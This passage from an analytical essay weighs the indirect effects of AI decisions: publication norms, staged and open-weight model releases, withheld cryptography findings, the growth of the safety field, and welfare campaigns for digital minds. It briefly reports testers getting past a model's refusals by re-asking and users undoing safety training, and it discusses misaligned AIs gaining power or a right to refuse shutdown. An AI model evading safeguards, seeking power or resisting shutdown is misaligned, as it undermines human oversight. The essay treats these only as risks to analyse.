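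Bostrom observes that secrecy keeps outside experts from making a system safer, but also from making it more capable. He gives two reasons, both of which could be investigated, why these effects may not be equal. The first is that developers get constant feedback about what their system can do and much less about whether it is safe. They can therefore deceive themselves more easily about safety, so outside critics should help more there. The second reason favours secrecy. Safety researchers would share most of their work anyway, so a general increase in openness gives them less than it gives everyone else.

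He ends up favouring openness about safety methods and developers' goals, and worrying most about sharing code and scientific ideas in the final stage of a race. A developer could start open and become secretive later, but then nobody could treat its early openness as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. That promise was one of the best reasons for openness.

### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

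In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask the narrower question of whether publishing a piece of research increases or reduces deliberate misuse. They leave out the other benefits of science, such as economic growth and public accountability, which might justify publishing something that makes misuse slightly easier.

How much harm attackers can do with published research depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Who falls into this zone depends on what researchers publish. A new scientific insight helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves, working code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

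Publication helps defenders only if they didn't already know about the problem, someone can find a solution, and the people at risk can adopt it without much effort or expense. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates then deliver it to millions of computers. That is why security researchers generally publish a flaw after giving the software's maker time to fix it.

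The conditions often fail elsewhere. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing methods for enriching uranium in the 1960s would have been even worse, because the design of a centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

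Shevlane and Dafoe think AI research often resembles the locks more than the software. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which is useful and hard to give up. Software that detects fake speech might help, but somebody would have to monitor ordinary calls to use it, and attackers can train their systems to evade detection. The companies best placed to defend against misuse, such as Facebook, also employ many AI researchers, so they need other people's publications less.

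They conclude tentatively that publication makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases. They reason from examples rather than measurements, so this is at best a reasonable hypothesis. But they break the claim that openness helps both sides into facts one can look up: who could find the result on their own, who could use it, and how long a fix would take.

### The staged release of GPT-2

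The first big test came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

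In the meantime, OpenAI watched online forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and attributed this to press coverage of the announcement. It found no large-scale misuse and nobody writing the necessary code. Solaiman and colleagues add that they could not observe the most capable groups, such as those working for governments.

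So the fears about GPT-2 itself did not come true in the period OpenAI studied. This doesn't show that the delay was pointless, because the largest model was unavailable for most of that time. It is also weak evidence about the strategy for later models. GPT-2's text still needed a lot of human supervision, so the model was not much use for mass deception, whether or not anyone could download it.

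The delay also depended on other people's cooperation. Students at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to show that withholding GPT-2 was futile. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his own replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Accidents can shorten a delay too. Stability AI, which makes image generators, planned to offer its Stable Diffusion model through a hosted service in 2022 before releasing the weights, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

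### Harm compared with what

Much of the later debate concerned open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Critics showed that such a model could give dangerous advice, and defenders replied that a search engine could give the same advice. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm that open models make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology.

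To estimate it for a particular kind of misuse, they would have researchers work through six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
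6. State the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Those six aren't necessarily wrong, but they can't establish by themselves that open models increase the danger. For example, one study found that a language model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but that information was already on the internet.

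Their two analyses reached different conclusions. They found that open models added little risk of attacks on software, because attackers had long used automated tools to find flaws, defenders could use the same tools, and there was no evidence that criminals had used open models for this purpose. They found a considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people. Open image models let people who can't edit photos make such images of a chosen person, sometimes on a phone, and these images had already harmed real victims. A closed model's developer can block such requests, but nobody can take back weights that people have downloaded.

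This is a better way to handle opposing arguments than declaring that they cancel out, because it gives different answers for different kinds of misuse. But Kapoor and colleagues say their method does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release and cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of. They also exclude scenarios in which AI takes over. The method therefore leaves out much of what worried Bostrom in 2017.

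The answers can also go out of date. The low estimate for software flaws was based on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption now looks much weaker.

### Open models in 2025 and 2026

In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on a set of short tasks, the best open model tested, the Chinese GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it was up to seven months behind. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

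One of the simulations was a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly half the cost. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company. But the models' built-in safeguards barely hindered the testers. One Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again.

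Meanwhile, Anthropic's closed model Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever recorded. It was not clear that the open models had caught up with these two. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a newer open model. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models, and it complied with requests to help with attacks.

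These results support one early fear, that dangerous abilities would reach open models without effective safeguards soon after they appeared in closed ones. They don't show how much damage followed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in real cyberattacks, and well-documented cases of AI-assisted fraud and blackmail, but little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. The evidence on cyberattacks comes from AI companies' own security analyses. A company can watch for misuse of a closed model on its own servers, but nobody can monitor every private copy of an open one, so a shortage of recorded attacks with open models is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

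The comparison with older technology has changed for biological weapons too. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which access to a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. Developers of open models can train them to refuse requests for such help, but users can undo that training.

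Releasing weights has also brought some of the benefits people hoped for. Researchers who study a model's internal workings often need its weights, and AISI uses open models for some of this work. Companies and hospitals can run an open model without sending private data to its developer. We know that releasing weights has some safety benefit, but nobody has measured how large it is.

The hope of spreading power more widely has partly come true. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, so a few companies have a lead but not a monopoly. The largest open models still require substantial computing power and expertise, which limits their use by poorer organisations and amateur criminals. The narrow gap also fits Bostrom's prediction of a closer race, though many other things could have narrowed it.

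Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, leave loss of control out of their list of dangers because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Several of them work for Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, and so have an interest in the answer. They may well be right that such evidence is lacking, but that is not evidence that openness has no effect on the danger. If openness left a leading developer too little time to finish its safety work, as Bostrom feared, there would be little sign of it until it was too late. The argument about loss of control is therefore still speculative, while the effect of openness on misuse can now be measured.

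### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In December 2026 two companies had to decide whether to publish something their models had found, a less common question than whether to release a model. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

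The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. The two companies see no immediate threat to the public but have brought forward their own switch to the newer standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

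Shevlane and Dafoe's factors make a strong case for withholding the methods. A remedy exists, but thousands of organisations have to adopt it separately, and even two companies that know exactly what is wrong need months to do so. Defenders can adopt the remedy without knowing how the attack works, while attackers can't do much without that knowledge. Publishing the methods would therefore help attackers a great deal and defenders only a little.

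Anthropic had published similar work on attacks that affected no system in use. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, and another on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Attackers therefore had little to gain, and other cryptographers could study the results.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check that the threat is distant, and a bank that doesn't know which algorithm is weak can't easily decide which systems to replace first. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, in a separate notice the same day, called the discoveries "a significant threat". Both statements could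 be true, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but the public can't tell whether they are. The Rupture Brief also objects that two companies and the officials they consult now hold this knowledge.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, accepts the need for care but wants research to continue. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to assess it and prepare a remedy. But she distinguishes this from slowing the research itself. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed. She also sees no reason to assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research would not stop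 adversaries from making them. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

Her distinction is a good one. If defenders stop looking, attackers may still find the weakness, and nobody will have begun to replace the vulnerable systems. The argument is weaker when attackers depend on the defenders' work, for instance by stealing it or using the same models. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in defence of continuing their research, and say that they are tightening security and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. But they give no date for publishing their methods. The longer they wait, the more they miss out on the open scrutiny that she considers the source of cryptography's strength.

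### "Someone else will find it anyway"

People who want to publish a dangerous result often say that someone else will find it anyway. This is an unusual cancellation argument, because they claim that the harm cancels out by occurring whether or not they publish, rather than by being offset by a possible benefit. The argument is sound if attackers would get the result on the same day either way.

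But something that would happen anyway usually happens later, and the delay can matter a lot. Suppose that replacing the vulnerable systems takes 12 months if the discoverer says nothing, nine months if they issue a warning without the method, and eight months if they publish everything. Attackers can use a published method at once. Otherwise, they have a constant chance each month of finding it themselves. The table uses these invented figures to show the expected number of months in which attackers have the method while the systems are still vulnerable.

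| Average time attackers need to find it | Say nothing | Warn but withhold the method | Publish everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 months | 8.2 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| 6 months | 6.8 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| 2 years | 2.6 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| 10 years | 0.6 | 0.3 | 8.0 |

Silence and full publication lead to equal exposure only if attackers would need about four and a quarter months on average to find the weakness themselves. If they would need much less, publishing is better than silence because it prompts the defenders to act. If they would need two years, publishing more than triples the exposure, even though somebody would very probably have found the weakness eventually.

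A warning leads to less expected exposure than silence in every row of the table, but only on the assumption that attackers learn nothing from it. In practice, knowing that a weakness exists gives people a reason to look for it. If the warning cut the attackers' average time to find the weakness from two years to six months, the expected exposure would be 4.3 months, which is worse than the 2.6 months from saying nothing. This is a good reason not to name the algorithm, although leaving out the name makes the warning less useful to defenders.

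So the argument depends mainly on how soon attackers would make the discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that such discoveries are fairly easy for anyone with a sufficiently advanced model. However, the companies don't say whether they found the same weaknesses, and both have models that attackers generally lack. Open models were four to seven months behind on hacking in mid-2026, but the gap in advanced mathematics could be quite different.

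Officials and testers could gather better evidence. Officials who know the dates and details could check now whether both companies found the same flaw within weeks of each other, which would support a short estimate much more than finding entirely different flaws would. Testers could give the best open models the problems that Anthropic solved in July, after making sure that the models had not seen the published answers, and record how many they solve. If the models solved most of them, withholding similar discoveries would gain little time.

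"Someone else" can also mean another researcher who is about to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ignore this possibility and ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. If ten laboratories have the same dangerous result and each publishes because the other nine will, everyone gets the result, even though each laboratory is right that its own paper makes no difference.

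This rule has a drawback when a laboratory knows for certain that a rival will publish tomorrow. Keeping quiet then gains the laboratory nothing, and it may lose the chance to publish the defence first. But such certainty is rare, and researchers can influence one another. The two replicas of GPT-2 are a small example. It was correct to predict in 2019 that students would copy the model, but one of those students decided not to publish after other researchers talked to him.

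Marginal risk has a similar weakness when developers measure it against the latest open model. Suppose each of ten releases raises the success rate of some attack by one percentage point over the release before it. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but the ten together add ten points. Comparing a new release with the latest open model is reasonable for a developer that can't affect what the others do. A government deciding on a rule for all of them should compare the whole series with no releases.

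## Whether to build up the AI safety field

Donors must decide whether to expand the AI safety field by paying for training programmes, research posts, campaigns and publicity. Having more people work on AI safety ought to reduce the risk. But people who worried about AI also helped found OpenAI and Anthropic, and safety researchers developed a training method that later helped turn language models into popular products. Some people in the field now suspect the field has made a catastrophe more likely.

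### How many people work on AI safety

The most recent count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, puts the field at the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 of them do technical research, and 500 work on policy, governance and advocacy. These numbers are rough because they come from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and an intuitive guess for each organisation. A commenter noticed that each revision had also raised the figures for earlier years, and inferred that the true number of technical researchers may be at least 50% higher than the current count. If so, there could be 900 to 1,200 of them.

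The technical side of AI safety has grown by about 21% a year. Another commenter said OpenAI alone had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000, and guessed that work on capabilities (making AI more powerful) was growing by 30 to 40% a year. At those rates, the safety field doubles about every three and a half years, but its share of all AI work shrinks by about a tenth each year.

The field's spending is harder to count than its people. Assuming each of its 1,100 people costs $250,000 a year, the total is about $275 million a year, excluding computing power. Habryka of LessWrong has guessed that the world invested between $200 billion and $500 billion in AI in 2023, which would make safety spending roughly 0.1% of that investment. A field this small is unlikely to have sped up AI much through its everyday work. If it did serious harm, it probably did so through a few unusually influential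 people and events.

### Warnings that attract builders

Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011 for the danger of drawing attention to an idea, even one that is already public. For example, investors and ambitious engineers who hear a warning that machines may soon outthink people also learn that such machines are possible and would be extremely powerful.

OpenAI is the main example. In a May 2015 email, later made public through Musk's lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in advanced AI, helped DeepMind find funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a position to know, though he may also have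 enjoyed teasing a prominent critic.

This is good evidence that warnings influenced the founders, but much weaker evidence of how much the warnings sped up AI, because Google had already bought DeepMind in 2014. Google researchers with no connection to AI safety invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the OpenAI researcher who first trained one on large amounts of ordinary text was not motivated by safety either. Without the warnings, the technology would probably still have arrived, though perhaps later and with fewer companies competing.

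*Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, by henryaj, compares the development of AI with that of nuclear weapons. When the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a chain reaction could power a bomb, he withheld his findings and urged colleagues to do the same. He pressed the United States to build the bomb only once he believed that Germany was building one. henryaj doubts that anyone was spending comparable sums on AI when safety-minded people began to build it. But Altman also had a rival in mind, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether fear of a rival actually motivates a decision to build or is only used to excuse it.

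Publicity could also do harm in other ways. Stories about AI turning on people end up in training data, and models may learn from them how people expect an AI to behave. Campaigns can also provoke opposition. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects by online creators and others since 2025, and that it plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump call safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. This opposition has several causes, including the companies' commercial interests, so it is unclear how much the campaigns contributed.

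### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Some safety money went directly to an AI developer. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended giving OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

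The grantmaker reasoned that its AI work would matter most if AI transformed society within 20 years. In that case, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. The grantmaker also expected a close relationship with OpenAI to make safety research more respectable and create jobs for people who wanted to do it. It was right about OpenAI's importance.

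The write-up is less careful about possible harm. It says general support for OpenAI is likely to be beneficial even without the partnership, but doesn't estimate how much the money might speed up AI. It also discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The grantmaker deserves credit for disclosing these ties, and they don't show that the grant was a mistake, but they mean that some of the advisers best able to judge the risks worked for the recipient.

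Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's actions. The most visible test of the board's power came in November 2023, after Karnofsky had left, when the board dismissed Altman. He returned within a week, and a board member who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy left the board. The seat did not give safety advocates lasting control, though a board seat can do good in less visible ways.

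The money may not have done much harm either, since OpenAI had other substantial funding and would probably have carried on without the grant. If the benefit and harm were both small, rather than large and offsetting, the grant is weak evidence about the field as a whole, whether its net effect was good or bad.

### Whether human feedback sped up AI

The best-documented dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, hoping it would lead to ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily judge. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of launch.

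Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers can't study how training on human judgments fails until somebody has made it work, and that more ambitious safety methods use many of the same parts. He thought the harm was small because companies could get similar results by training models on examples of good answers, and would have developed RLHF themselves once it was profitable. If RLHF had been held back, people also might not have seen what models could do until a more abrupt advance. His wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI a few days closer.

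Habryka disagreed. He saw RLHF as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also recalled that people who now said RLHF would have happened anyway had earlier defended working on it by saying it might not happen without them. Anyone who excuses the harm of that work by saying RLHF would have happened anyway also has to give the work less credit for its benefits.

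Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than they had seemed to once they gave numbers. Ten billion dollars was 2 to 5% of Habryka's figure for total investment, and Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size. Christiano thought that releasing ChatGPT would make advanced AI arrive one to four weeks sooner. Habryka thought it would be 8 to 16 weeks, because the new money would go more directly towards advanced AI and because the release had started a race between Google and Microsoft.

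Both estimates cover ChatGPT's whole effect, and RLHF's share of it is hard to isolate. OpenAI had trained one earlier model on the answers that human reviewers rated highest, and had trained its successor with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the successor was only modestly better, though the two models may also have learned from different text. Habryka pointed to Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that became notorious in early 2023 for its hostility to users. If Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, as the writer Gwern Branwen guessed, the cheaper substitutes for RLHF might not yield a product that a company could sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Sydney is therefore poor evidence about the best available substitute, but it does suggest that average scores on ordinary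 tasks understate what RLHF is worth to a company that fears embarrassment.

One critic argued that safety researchers' work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that most science mainly makes things happen sooner, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefits before calling the net effect negative. He is right on both points, but the benefits don't obviously outweigh the harm.

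If the work brought dangerous AI forward by four days, the safety field would lose its last four days of preparation, or 12 person-years for a field of 1,100 people. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. The middle of his range for that effect is 12 weeks, and half of that is six weeks, or 127 person-years. By this crude measure, starting early on RLHF helped safety if it saved later researchers more work than the field lost. The true loss could be higher, since the field may be larger by the end and governments would lose the same time.

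Christiano himself gave a reason to lower the estimate of the benefit. The methods he hoped to build on top of RLHF needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so researchers would have lost less by waiting than he thought at the time.

Motives are also disputed. *What just happened?* argues that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic twisted the idea of "alignment research" towards boosting capabilities. Its author admits downvoting an earlier post on the subject, probably out of fear that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. If others had the same fear, the lack of criticism at the time is weak evidence that the work was safe.

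### Anthropic and the people who moved

Christiano thought there was a stronger case against safety-minded people helping to train large language models at all. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, then left and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. They promised to be more careful than their rivals, and some of their early money came from people who also funded AI safety, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried.

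Tallinn has since defended investing in Anthropic, arguing that it would have raised the money from ordinary venture capitalists, as other companies started by former OpenAI staff did, and that he spends his profits from AI on making it safer. The investment is also a hedge, because it pays most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work most needs money. He concedes that the criticism is fair if investors should choose as though deciding for everyone who reasons as they do, since a refusal by all the safety-minded investors and founders might have stopped Anthropic even though one refusal would not have.

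Anthropic has also drawn in many of the field's workers. *Have we already lost?* estimates that by 2026 it employed more than half of the available AI safety talent, weighted by skill, and raises the concern that little of the field remains outside the company. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin says dozens of people at Anthropic work on capabilities because they believe it is good for the company to be at the frontier, though they would refuse the same job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He thinks they are mistaken and that Anthropic's part in the race makes disaster more likely and brings it closer. Independent groups lose people too. For example, some researchers left Epoch AI, which donors had supported to track AI progress, to start an AI company.

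Safety-minded employees can also do good from inside AI companies. According to henryaj's essay, Anthropic had a version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT but kept it as a private research preview, so Anthropic did not start the AI boom. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reports, Amodei, several of his co-founders and senior people at rival companies signed the request for tools to slow AI down. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned that September, he said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreeing with Coxon and adding that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Warnings from insiders are probably more persuasive than the same warnings from outsiders, but they come from people whose company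 is in the AI race.

Whether the field has done more good than harm depends partly on how broadly one counts its effects. If DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic count as products of the safety movement, the movement should also get credit for the researchers, officials and executives who now take the danger seriously. Anyone who argues that the companies would have existed anyway should ask whether the benefits would have too. In a discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, a sceptic suggested that companies had their own commercial reasons to study the inner workings of their models, so the movement may deserve little credit for that research. Discounting what would have happened anyway reduces both the harms and the benefits, and it isn't clear which it reduces more.

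### High-footprint and low-footprint capacity building

Donors who don't know what will help can try to build capacity, leaving their successors better placed to decide. DiGiovanni divides capacity building into two kinds. The high-footprint kind changes the outside world a lot, by building a movement, spreading values, or gaining influence over how companies and governments develop AI. The low-footprint kind is meant to change little except the donor's own position, for instance by saving money, doing research and sharing it selectively, or getting to know a few influential people with very similar priorities.

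The argument for high-footprint work is that the future should go better if people with good values have more power in it. DiGiovanni objects that "power" covers many things, such as access to advanced AI, influence over governments and safety from extinction, and that gaining one can mean losing another. Helping the United States win an AI race might strengthen liberal democracy but also make a badly aligned superintelligence more likely. A movement may also attract people who hear that AI is powerful and ignore the warnings about its risks, as the founding of OpenAI suggests.

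He thinks it's also unclear whether low-footprint work is good or bad overall. Someone who saves money for later may inspire others to do the same, and a project that needed the money now may fail. Someone who spends an evening studying which interventions are robust may become attached to an idea that turns out worse than what they would otherwise have done. He acknowledges that these examples look like nitpicks, but thinks people dismiss them because they give special weight to intended effects.

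The objection is stronger for high-footprint work, where the harms have known mechanisms and at least one plausible historical case. The worry about the evening of study nearly passes the swapping test, since an evening spent on something else could just as easily lead to a bad idea. If those possibilities cancel, the ordinary benefit of knowing more remains. The worry about saving does not pass, because delaying a gift can miss a chance that giving now would not. So there is a reasonable case that quiet research is good in expectation, and a weaker one for saving money while AI advances quickly.

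### A sign flip or a misjudged risk

People once thought early publicity about AI risk was clearly good, then discovered that it might have helped start the companies they feared. DiGiovanni argues from this example that if such reversals keep happening, there are probably more to come, and today's confident judgments are unreliable for reasons nobody has thought of.

Ben West, a member of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, challenged him on this in July 2026 in the question-and-answer thread *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026). West asked for the clearest case in which people had been confident that something was good, then learned of a new consideration and became confident that it was bad. He doubted that publicity about AI was such a case, since most of those involved had probably thought all along that it might do harm.

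DiGiovanni replied that a judgment is fragile if a new consideration turns a positive expectation into a negative one, regardless of how confident people were when they made it. He offered the clearer example of campaigns against eating beef, which can lead people to eat more chickens and so increase the number of animals that suffer.

West answered that people had known about both problems. Bostrom had named attention hazards by 2011, and at a conference in 2015 somebody told West that Yudkowsky's research institute was doing more harm than good for this reason. West had read about the problem with chickens in a post from 2007. He thought people had misjudged risks they already knew about. He added that the movement used to talk constantly about finding new considerations of this kind, and that most of what it discusses now is a more precise version of what it discussed in 2016.

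DiGiovanni answered that people had been only "coarsely" aware of the danger. They knew that publicity might backfire but could not picture the particular chain of events, so they gave the danger too little weight. This may be true, but it makes his claim very hard to test, because almost any misjudged risk looks vague in hindsight. The chain was also not especially hard to imagine, since Szilard had worried about a similar one in the 1930s.

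West is more convincing on this example. The distinction matters in practice because people can improve their estimate of a risk they know about, for instance by asking founders what influenced them, but not of one nobody has thought of. Still, one example does not settle the wider argument. A third participant, mal_graham, thought the movement was too young to provide good examples and suggested gunpowder, which alchemists discovered while looking for eternal life. They could hardly have foreseen modern warfare. West found such examples less compelling than they first appear, partly because research on the persistence of historical effects tends to find weaker effects than people expect.

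West also asked whether a good theory of "movements trying to shape transformative technologies" would help. Such a theory might be built by studying Szilard's circle and other scientists who warned about their own fields, and how often their warnings sped up what they warned against. DiGiovanni agreed that more knowledge could in principle end our cluelessness but suspected that this theory would not be enough. Methods that predict the next few years well may not work for the far future, and a theory of everything that matters there would be impossibly complicated.

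A donor who wants to know only whether publicity brings dangerous AI closer could use the theory well before it met that standard. It would help much less in judging whether humanity's survival makes the whole future better, which is the question DiGiovanni needs answered. Even the donor would have few cases to rely on, and historians still disagree about some of them.

### Finding a balance and assuming one

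If someone investigated all these episodes and found that the good and bad effects had roughly balanced, that finding would have a margin of error. As with a pause, the net effect could still be tens of millions of expected deaths caused or prevented.

Assuming that effects balance out because the evidence is unclear is a different matter. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, assumes this about the random effects that any act has on who is born in later centuries, and there the assumption is reasonable. Extending it to the founding of OpenAI would mean treating several specific mechanisms as random. DiGiovanni also rejects the assumption for effects that nobody has thought of. When a commenter replied that he must then know which way the errors lean and should correct for it, he answered that the evidence points in several directions and nobody knows how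 to combine it.

Even a well-supported finding about the past would not settle the next grant, because the effects of spending have changed:

| Channel | In the past | For a new grant in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings attract founders and investors | Influenced the founding of OpenAI | Probably weak, since investors already know that AI is powerful |
| Safety money supports AI companies | The 2017 grant and early investment in Anthropic | Avoidable, and the companies have plenty of other money |
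| Safety staff move to capabilities | Amodei and others built leading models | Possibly stronger, since one AI company now hires so many of them |
| Safety methods improve products | RLHF, with estimates from days to weeks | Depends on the project |
| Research and policy reduce the danger | More researchers, and more concern among executives and officials | Less time remains, but researchers can study far more capable models |

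The attention hazard is the most famous argument against building the field, but it is now probably among the weakest. The risk that people move into capabilities work deserves more weight, and a training programme can measure part of it by recording where its graduates work five years later. Suppose each graduate who does safety work does one unit of good, and each who goes into capabilities because of the programme does *k* units of harm. The programme breaks even when the share going into capabilities is 1/(1 + *k*), which is half if *k* is 1 and a quarter if *k* is 3. Graduates who would have joined an AI company anyway don't count against it. The programme can find out the share fairly easily, but *k* depends on how much one more engineer speeds up a race, and estimates of that differ at least as widely as Christiano's and Habryka's estimates for ChatGPT.

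## Whether to campaign for the welfare of digital minds

Most people in the AI safety field want to protect humans from AI, but some also want to protect AI from mistreatment. A digital mind is a computer system that has experiences, and some AI systems may turn out to be digital minds that can suffer. A campaign for their welfare would ask companies, governments and the public to treat AIs decently in case they can suffer.

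DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, uses a campaign for the welfare of digital minds as an example. He mentions the hopes that it might prevent people from mistreating AIs on an enormous scale and that it might improve relations between AIs and people, since even misaligned AIs (those whose goals conflict with ours) may cooperate more with people who treat them well. The objection is that sympathy for AIs could help a misaligned one gain power, because most people want humans to keep AIs under tight control but might change their minds if they came to see AIs as persons.

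These arguments all rest on plausibility, without measurements to support them. They also fail the swapping test, because declining to campaign would not make anyone more sympathetic to AIs. How much the objection matters probably depends on what the campaign asks for. Giving AIs a right to refuse shutdown would weaken human control far more than making their training less distressing.

Someone could accept all this, weigh the known hopes and dangers as well as possible, and still use a cancellation argument for the effects nobody has thought of, which any campaign this unusual will have. They might say that these effects could equally well be good or bad, and so count them as zero.

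### Unawareness and the catch-all

DiGiovanni calls the difficulty unawareness. It includes possibilities no one has thought of and those people have thought of only in outline. For example, "a misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which the AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe.

The usual way to account for futures that nobody has described is to add a catch-all, "everything else", to the list of possible futures. The list is then complete, but it is hard to say how good or bad "everything else" would be, or how a campaign would affect it.

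Greaves and MacAskill have argued that this is ordinary uncertainty, which expected value calculations already handle. A commenter gave the example of a die. Nobody could list every position in which it might come to rest, but anyone can state the chance of a six. DiGiovanni answered that the missing detail doesn't matter to a gambler, who cares only about the number on top, but almost all of it matters to someone who wants to increase total welfare across all of space and time.

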